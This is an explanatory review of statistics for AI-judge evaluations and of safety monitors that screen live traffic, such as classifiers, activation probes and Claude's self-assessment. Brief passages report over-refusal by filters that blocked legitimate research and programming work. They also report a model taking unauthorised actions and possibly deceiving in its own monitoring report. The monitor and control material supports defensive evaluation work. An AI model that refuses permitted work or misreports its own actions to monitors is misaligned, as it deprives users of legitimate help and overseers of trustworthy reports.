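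Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel's accurate members contribute most to reducing the bias. Their regression doesn't support that, because it averages the members' individual ratios instead of measuring each panel's own ratio. More accurate groups of judges have higher ratios in the regression, which is expected when a low false-positive rate on other models' outputs makes the denominator small.

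For a benchmark, it's better to use the same judges for every target model, from families that aren't being compared, than to leave out only the judge from each target's own family. Leaving out a different judge each time would give the models different panels, and differences between the panels' error rates could be as unfair as a judge's bias towards its own family. If there aren't enough good judges from other families, the developer needs human labels for a sample of each model's outputs.

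### When one judge reads another's conclusion

Judges trained on different data can still make the same mistake if one sees another's conclusion. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six AI agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, such as manufacturing, inspection and shipping, and each filed a report. In some runs, Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps. A different model, Qwen3-30B, then read the reports and said whether there was a fault and where it had started. "Positive" here means there was a fault.

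In 7,996 fault-free runs where no agent had reported a problem, the auditor never reported one either. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor often repeated it and blamed a step that was not at fault. It did so in 34% of 2,868 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 63% of 281 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. With the Claude agents, the auditor was more likely to report a fault after a false alarm (75%) than in runs that had a real fault (40%).

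Arslan concludes that the auditor relays alarms more than it checks them. The false alarms are good evidence for this. The 7,996 silent runs are weaker evidence, because the auditor was right to find no fault in them, so they don't show whether it would notice a fault that every agent had missed.

The clearest evidence comes from deleting only the phrase where an agent named the step it suspected, and leaving the rest of the reports unchanged. The table shows how often the auditor identified the right step in runs with a fault.

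| Agents | Their suspicion | Phrase included | Phrase deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

The auditor could have found many of these faults, but the agents' wrong suggestions misled it. They misled stronger auditors too. Removing the GPT-4.1 Mini agents' wrong suggestions raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 14% to 53%.

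Deleting the phrase also removes useful information when the agents are right. With the GPT-4.1 Mini agents, deletion gains 41.2 points when they are wrong and loses 14.7 when they are right, so it helps overall if they are wrong more than about 26% of the time. For the Claude agents, the threshold is about 25%. In a second simulation of a software delivery process, deletion had no clear downside, apparently because the rest of the record contained enough evidence to find the fault.

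Judges on a panel should therefore give their verdicts without seeing one another's. The same applies when a stronger judge reviews outputs that a cheaper one has flagged. If the reviewer needs to know why an output was flagged, an operator can show it the relevant passage but not the first judge's conclusion.

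## How can a rate measured by an imperfect judge be corrected?

The share of outputs that a judge labels "yes" usually differs from the share that should be labeled "yes". Suppose a judge that checks answers for correctness labels 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones "yes". If 25% of a target model's answers are correct, the judge will label 0.9 × 25% + 0.3 × 75%, or 45%, of them "yes". With 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval for that share runs from 42% to 48%. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 45% rather than the true 25%.

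Let θ be the true share of yes cases, q1 the judge's true-positive rate and q0 its specificity (one minus its false-positive rate). By the formula that Collot and colleagues used to compare judges, the share of outputs that the judge labels "yes" is

p = q1 · θ + (1 − q0) · (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1) · θ, and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

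This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.6 for this judge.

| Share the judge accepts | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 45% | 25% |
| 51% | 35% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% |

The raw share is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out. A raw share below 30% or above 90% gives an impossible estimate, such as −5% for a raw share of 27%. Chance can push an estimate slightly outside the possible range, but a large excess suggests that the error rates are wrong for these outputs. If J is zero, no correction is possible because the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

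### How precise is the corrected rate?

In practice, a developer has to estimate q1 and q0 from a labelled set, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² · q0(1 − q0) / m0 + θ² · q1(1 − q1) / m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of judged outputs, and *m*0 and *m*1 are the numbers of labelled no cases and yes cases. For a raw share of 45%, with 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each class, the terms in the square brackets are:

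| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Which 1,000 outputs the judge read | 0.00025 | 17% |
| The judge's specificity, from 100 no cases | 0.00118 | 80% |
| The judge's true-positive rate, from 100 yes cases | 0.00006 | 4% |

Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.0041, or a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. The corrected rate is 25% ± 13 points with 95% confidence. For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the calculation, partly by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each labelled class. The adjusted interval here is 11% to 37%.

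The number of human labels limits the precision here. Judging a million outputs instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only from 12.6 to 11.5 points, while doubling the number of labels would reduce it to 9.6.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 sorted into similar and not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new error rates consistent with those counts. The false-positive rate is estimated from only three mistakes, and its exact 95% interval is about 1% to 9%. If similar pairs are rare, this will be the main source of uncertainty in the corrected rate, however many pairs GPT-5.4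 classifies.

### Dividing the labels between yes and no cases

In the 45% example, most of the uncertainty comes from the no cases, so they should get more of the labels. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of

*m*0 / *m*1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

A developer can estimate the error rates from a pilot of about ten labels per class, then use them to divide the rest of the budget between the classes. For 200 labels, the rule gives 136 no cases and 64 yes cases, which reduces the margin from 12.6 to 11.3 points. The rule assumes that q0 and q1 are both close to 1, which isn't true of this judge. Minimising the full variance formula gives 164 no cases and 36 yes cases, which reduces the margin to 11.0 points.

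The developer learns an output's true class only after someone labels it, so a developer who wants a particular split may pay for labels that go unused. Choosing the split is hardly worth the effort here, because a random sample of 200 outputs would contain about 150 no cases and 50 yes cases and give a margin of 11.1 points. It matters more when one class is very rare.

### Would the labels be better on their own?

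A random sample of 200 labels also measures the true share directly. If 25% of the outputs are yes cases, the margin of error is 6 points, about half that of the Rogan-Gladen estimate from the same labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the number of yes cases among them.

Lee and colleagues calculate when Rogan-Gladen is the more precise of the two, assuming unlimited judged outputs. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes, it must be right more than about 85% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true share is between 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy, that range widens to between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

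### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses information that the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. It takes the judge's yes rate on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the amount by which the judge's yes rate exceeds the true rate on the labelled ones.

Suppose people answer "yes" for 28% of 200 randomly chosen outputs and the judge answers "yes" for 48% of the same outputs, so the judge overstates the rate by 20 points. If the judge answers "yes" for 45% of the other 1,000 outputs, prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts those 20 points and estimates the rate at 25%.

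A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the sample:

estimate = human yes rate + λ · (judge's yes rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's yes rate on labelled outputs)

The judge's yes rate is three points higher on the labelled outputs than on the rest, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many yes cases. If this difference is given a weight λ of 0.38, the estimate is 28% − 0.38 × 3%, or about 27%. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the estimate's variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

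In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, for yes/no labels, no standard method has lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. Both results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all the outputs. The next table applies their formulas to 200 randomly sampled labelled outputs and 1,000 other judged outputs, with a true share of 25%.

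| Method | Margin with q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 | Margin with q1 = q0 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.0 points | ±6.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±11.1 points | ±4.6 points |
| PPI | ±7.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points | ±3.6 points |

With the weaker judge, only PPI++ improves on the labels alone, and not by much. With the stronger one, every method does.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The judges' raw verdicts were unreliable, and in some combinations their intervals never contained the true rate.

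PPI++ was clearly the best of these corrections, but the judges added little to the labels. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, which alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the standard formula. Most of the judges had a J below 0.35 on this task.

### How many labels is a judge worth?

The value of a judge under PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, express it in terms of the quantities above:

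ρ² = J² · θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

With *m* random labels among *N* outputs in total, PPI++ is about as precise as

*m* / [1 − ρ² · (1 − *m*/*N*)]

labels would be on their own. The weaker judge in the table has a ρ² of 0.27, so 200 labels do the work of 259. The stronger one has a ρ² of 0.76, so they do the work of 548.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in simulations made the labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to be worth using. A judge can fall below 0.2 just because yes cases are rare. With q1 and q0 both at 0.95, ρ² is 0.76 when 25% of outputs are yes cases but only 0.14 when 1% are, because most of the judge's yes verdicts are then wrong.

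Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen labels per model or condition. As with testing a cutoff, these labels should be separate from those used to tune the judge's prompt, or the correction will be too small. The usual assumptions also fail if developers choose which outputs to label based on what looks most informative so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

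### When the new outputs differ from the labelled ones

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its wider intervals, because they show that it remains unbiased under distribution shift. This holds only if the shift changes the base rate but not the judge's error rates. In their simulation, the base rate was 50% among the new outputs and between 25% and 75% in the labelled set. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI did not.

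The table below shows what each method would estimate on average with unlimited judged outputs. The true share among the new outputs is 25% in both columns. In the first column, the labelled set had a base rate of 50%, and the judge's error rates are unchanged (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7). In the second, the base rate is unchanged, but the judge's false-positive rate has risen from 30% to 40%.

| Method | Only the base rate changed | Only the false-positive rate changed |
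|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 45% | 52.5% |
| Old human labels alone | 50% | 25% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 25% | 37.5% |
| PPI | 35% | 32.5% |
| PPI++ | 41% | 28% |

Rogan-Gladen is exactly right in the first column and the worst of the three corrections in the second. Its error is

[(1 − θ) · (rise in the false-positive rate) + θ · (rise in the true-positive rate)] / J

or 0.75 × 10 / 0.6 = 12.5 points here. Collecting more labels from the old source wouldn't reduce the error, and the interval doesn't allow for it. When yes cases are rare, the false-positive rate matters most, as Shen and colleagues point out. If 1% of outputs are harmful and J is 0.9, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate more than doubles the estimate, to 2.1%.

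A judge's error rates can differ between two sets of outputs even when the judge and prompt are the same, because each rate is an average over easy and hard cases. So Lee and colleagues' justification for assuming constant error rates, that developers use the same judge and prompt on both sets, isn't enough. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of obviously wrong answers and 55% of subtly wrong ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its false-positive rate is 30%. If 70% of a better target model's wrong answers are subtly wrong, the rate rises to 40%, even though the judge accepts each kind at the same rate as before.

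Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as length and style could break the assumption. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's rate, and combining the results. This works if the groups capture what makes an output hard to judge, but each group needs its own labels.

Rogan-Gladen is the better choice when the labelled set has a different base rate from the outputs being measured, but there is good reason to think the judge's error rates are the same on both. The base rates might differ, for instance, because the developer chose equal numbers of yes and no cases for the labelled set. If people can label a random sample of the outputs being measured, PPI++ is better.

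### Comparing two target models

If a judge has the same error rates on two models' outputs, dividing the difference between the models' measured rates by J corrects it. This changes the size of the gap but not which model is ahead. The judge's error rates often differ between target models, however, and applying the same correction to both can then make the comparison worse.

Suppose two models each answer 25% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, but it also accepts 40% of the first model's wrong answers and 30% of the second's. It therefore accepts 52.5% of the first model's answers and 45% of the second's, a false gap of 7.5 points. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates on the second model gives 37.5% and 25%, which widens the false gap to 12.5 points.

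Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and judged whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the labelled set. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

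| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the raw verdicts and the shared correction both ranked the wrong model higher, with intervals that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty about the ranking, but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model higher, although its interval also missed the true difference.

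The judges faced an unusually difficult task. The true label also depended only on the final answer, so some of their apparent errors may have been fair rejections of bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Fiedler used a single split between labelled and test questions, so the study doesn't show how often each method fails. It does show that a correction can reverse a comparison or exaggerate an existing error.

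PPI++ still needs separate labels for each model. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses labels for one model's outputs to correct another model's rate, only λ = 1/J removes the bias, where λ is the weight on the judge's verdicts and J is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The estimate is then identical to the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each target model and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the correction shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that the rates can be shared. In the mathematics results, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, and the shared correction still gave a wrong estimate. With 100 labelled wrong answers per model, the margin on the difference between false-positive rates of 30% and 40% is about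 13 points, so the developer could easily miss this 10-point difference, which shifts the estimate by 12.5 points.

Comparisons based on a judge's raw verdicts can be misleading even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good groups of outputs, using a judge with a systematic bias. In one setting, where the kappa between the judge and people was 0.81, tests on the raw yes/no verdicts found a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With prediction-powered inference (PPI), the rate stayed close to 5%.

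### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* gives a test for this that uses a small human-labelled set and a large set of judge verdicts. "Positive" now means that the response is a failure. The test starts by assuming that the true failure rate is at or above the limit α, and it certifies the model only if the judge flags too few outputs for that to be plausible:

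1. Estimate the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) from the labelled set.
2. Calculate the share of outputs the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly α, which is α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.
3. Subtract a margin for uncertainty about the judged sample and both error rates. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model, the margin is 1.645 standard errors.
4. Certify the model if the judge flags a smaller share than the result.

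The squared standard error is

α′(1 − α′) / n + α² · TPR(1 − TPR) / m1 + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR) / m0

where *m*1 and *m*0 are the numbers of labelled failures and non-failures. This is the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen variance, with the true rate set to the limit.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of other outputs. The judge would flag 13.5% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged outputs and 200 labeled outputs, ten of them failures, the margin is 2.9 points, so a model passes if the judge flags less than 10.6% of its outputs. The judge would flag about 9.25% of outputs from a model with a true failure rate of 5%, and that model would pass about 79% of the time.

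The same 200 labels without the judge would certify that model about 84% of the time, so here the judge makes the test weaker. *Noisy but Valid* proves that, in large samples, the judge helps only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² · TPR(1 − TPR) / θ + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

where θ is the model's true failure rate. For this judge, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.23. If its false-positive rate were 1% instead of 5%, the two sides would be 0.79 and 0.56, and the model would pass about 98% of the time. At a true-positive rate of 90%, the judge needs a false-positive rate of about 2% or less to be useful here.

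*Noisy but Valid* describes its limit on wrongful certification as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. That error could matter when there are few labelled failures. In a sample of 200 labels from a model exactly at the 10% failure limit, about 20 would be failures. A judge with a true-positive rate of 90% would catch all 20 about 12% of the time. The formula would then put the judge's true-positive rate at 100% with no uncertainty, which makes the test too lenient. The paper suggests exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

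*Noisy but Valid* tests its method on two small toxicity classifiers, using the Jigsaw and Hate Speech datasets, and on the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B, using SafeRLHF. The judges were mostly Llama models. The rate of wrongful certification stayed at about 5%, as intended. The method certified good models more often than a test using human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and less often when it was poor. Tests based on PPI usually did better still, but the method in *Noisy but Valid* also estimates the judge's error rates, which show the developer whether misses or false alarms are the main problem.

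No method did as well as the same test with the judge's true error rates known in advance. Shen and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by estimating the failure rate and both error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the labelled set makes plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Doing it separately for each level of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, which is equivalent to a margin of error about 16% narrower. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If a developer instead fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the estimate stays biased however much data they collect.

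## What happens when a judge screens live traffic?

When a judge screens live traffic, each error either blocks a user's legitimate request or lets a harmful reply through. A researcher can correct a benchmark score afterwards for the judge's average errors, but an operator can't undo individual errors that way. In this section, "positive" means harmful.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes judges that work during a conversation and judges that work after it. Real-time classifiers can stop a reply before the user has read all of it, but they have to be fast and use little compute. Offline monitors can use stronger models because they read the conversation later, but by then the user has already received the reply. Late detection helps less against someone who needs only one or two answers, but it still helps against the misuse that Anthropic considered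 most likely, in which a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the approach behind Anthropic's later real-time filters. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules defining harmful and harmless content, and fine-tuned language models to apply it. One classifier read the user's prompt. Another read the reply as the target model wrote it and updated its score after every token. Once the score reached the cutoff, the system withheld the rest of the reply. The highest score therefore decides the label, so a long harmless reply has more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one.

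An early prototype judge, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers then expanded the rules about harmless content, reset the cutoffs and switched to a smaller judge. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the target model alone. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased computation by 23.7%.

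The 0.38-point figure applies to a narrow criterion. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the same methods produced a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with three successors. The first replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, because some replies look harmless without the prompt. The second added a classifier that needs less compute as a first stage. The third, the production version, instead used a probe on the target model's internal activity as the first stage.

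| System | Computation, relative to the 2025 design | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Prompt and reply read together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's 0.05% with the original study's 0.38%. The 0.073% in the table is a better comparison because it comes from the same study as the 0.05%, and by that measure refusals fell by about a third. Two of the other designs had even fewer refusals. The production version's main advantage is that it uses less compute. If the 2025 design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the target model, the new one would add less than 1%.

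The 0.05% comes from a month of scoring real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where a classifier's verdicts are recorded but don't affect users. It includes correct refusals as well as false alarms, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. It doesn't measure misses, for which Anthropic relied on paid testers. They found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's failure rate, they would have found about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the evidence that the new system misses less is weaker than it looks in the table.

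### How stages combine

In a two-stage system, the average cost of judging an exchange is

cost of the first judge + share passed on × cost of the second judge

In the version with two classifiers, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the second classifier on everything would require, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that average. The production version used a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because the target model has already done most of the computation. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage accounted for nearly all the remaining compute.

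The price of this saving is that recall multiplies:

overall recall = recall of the first judge × recall of the second judge on the harmful cases it receives

If the first judge sends 99% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 89%. If the first sends only 80%, the system catches 72%, and even a perfect second judge couldn't raise that above 80%. The first judge therefore needs a low cutoff. In the version with two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set this cutoff so that the vast majority of their known attacks went to the second classifier.

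The second judge's recall has to be measured on cases that the first judge forwarded to it. If a developer tests the two judges separately on the same harmful exchanges and measures recalls of 80% and 90%, the combined recall could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how much their misses overlap. More overlap raises the combined recall here, whereas it weakens a panel that decides by majority vote.

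False alarms fall in the same way. The production version's probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused only about one in 110 of those exchanges. A first judge can raise many false alarms without harming users if the second judge removes them.

The first stage can also screen for topic instead of danger. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first tier checks whether content is about biology, and a model that takes more compute to run then judges the content that is. Topic is presumably easier to identify than danger, but screening for it sends all of a biologist's ordinary work to the second judge.

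Anthropic's production version combines the second classifier's logit with the probe's rather than replacing it. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so a probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −4 give −0.15, slightly on the harmless side. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, a probe and a classifier together did better than either alone, and better than two classifiers together. The probe's and classifier's scores were less closely correlated than those of the two classifiers, so each could correct more of the other's mistakes. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used to measure the results, which inflates the combination's measured performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

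A filter's recall must also be multiplied by the share of traffic it reads. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were not running on platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. Testing the classifier itself would not have revealed this gap. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought.

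### Monitors at a 5% false-positive rate

Separate monitors are now standard for frontier models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), but those that read text can add considerable delay and cost. Reading the target model's internal activity avoids much of this. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to read this activity at every token. They set its cutoff to flag at most 5% of harmless records of agents' work. It caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general model that read the text. The classifier slowed the target model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it needed an additional graphics processor.

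*Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a text guard model that activates only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.1% for the next best model. For harmful responses, the figures were 93.2% and 65.7%.

A false-positive rate of 5% is 100 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system refused. A judge at that cutoff could select cases for a second judge to review, but on its own it would block far too much legitimate work. Neither 5% figure comes from live traffic, where the rate could differ.

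### Claude's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which the target model is also the judge. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

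The method adds little computation because the system has stored the intermediate results from Claude's reading of the conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2% on production traffic.

At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, not how much real misuse Claude caught.

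The difference could be large. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Claude flags 780 of these 1,000 flagged conversations, of which between 580 and 780 are harmful. It might also have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall could be anything from 58% to 98%. The false-positive rate has the same problem, because a harmful conversation that only Claude flagged counts as a false alarm.

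According to 凤凰网, Claude learned the task from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was then rewarded partly for giving similar priority scores. This training may lead Claude to repeat the stronger model's mistakes, so the two could agree even where both are wrong. Measuring these shared mistakes would require human labels on a random sample of conversations, including ones that neither model flagged.

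There is better evidence that self-assessment adds to Anthropic's other monitors. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. 凤凰网 describes one case in which it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

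The method also seems to depend more on general ability than on memorised categories. In an experiment with four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category barely fell.

### Context or independence?

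Self-assessment gives the judge the whole conversation and the target model's full ability with little extra computation, but the judge is no longer independent. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate moderator may reason poorly, but the user's manipulation of the main model hasn't affected it. If a user has persuaded Claude to help, the same persuasion may affect its assessment. A misunderstanding can also carry over into the assessment, as may have happened with the judges that passed their own faulty code.

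*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that general models often answered questions that they correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large. Asking a model for a separate verdict can therefore catch requests that it failed to refuse. This only partly supports self-assessment, because a model that classifies an isolated question hasn't first been drawn into a long conversation.

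The loss of independence matters most when Claude has complied with a harmful request. The overall agreement rate of 78% combines those conversations with ones in which Claude refused, which shows that it had noticed the problem. Separate figures for the two groups would be more informative.

O'Shei expects operators to combine self-assessment with fixed rules that the model can't override through reasoning. Operators could also keep a separate classifier. If one monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations, another catches 70%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 94%. If the second catches only conversations that the first also catches, the total stays at 80%. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer, and the evidence supports that role. Self-assessment would be a weak real-time filter. In a test reported by 凤凰网, using it to block conversations reduced attackers'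 success rate only from 79% to 54%.

Self-assessment is an even weaker check on Claude itself. It has recorded Claude taking actions that users hadn't authorised, but a model that can deceive a user in its reply could also deceive in its report.

### What reaches the reviewers

A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for people to read every flag. A million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, or a working day for about 42 people. As in the earlier million-output example, most flags would be false alarms if harmful conversations were rare.

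Anthropic reduces the load by ranking flags using the priority score in each assessment. The system also groups the day's flags by organisation every night, according to the news site ifeng (凤凰网). Accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team.

Suppose an account has 20 conversations in a day and reviewers see it only if at least three are flagged. If all 20 are harmless and errors are independent, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate will send the account to reviewers on about one day in 1,000. If five of the 20 are harmful and the monitor flags 78% of harmful conversations, reviewers will see the account about 93% of the time. Grouping conversations by account can therefore make a monitor that is too imprecise for single conversations useful for detecting persistent misuse. However, the three-flag rule will miss an account with only one or two harmful conversations.

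Errors from the same account aren't independent, though. A security researcher might trigger the same false alarm all day and look like a persistent attacker. To prevent this, an administrator can describe the authorised work in the assessment instruction. Claude then passes conversations that match the description and continues to flag others.

Overall recall also depends on review, because it is the monitor's recall multiplied by the reviewers' recall. If reviewers have time to check only half of the harmful accounts that the monitor finds, the system loses half of the monitor's recall, however accurate the reviewers are.

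### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Users notice a filter's false positives more than any of its other drawbacks. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered complaints that Claude Fable 5 limited what AI researchers and developers could do with it without making this clear. Anthropic first defended the restriction, which concerned frontier language model development, then agreed to make it visible. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

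In a fuller statement posted by Willison (2026), Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and cause very few false alarms. This is a real advantage, but users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so a hidden filter also deprives the operator of evidence about its errors. After the change, flagged requests went openly to Claude Opus 4.8.

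it-daily's *False Positives* reports a different complaint from programmers, that words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook" in a project's files could make Fable 5 block a request or switch to the older model. The article describes individual failures and doesn't show how common they were.

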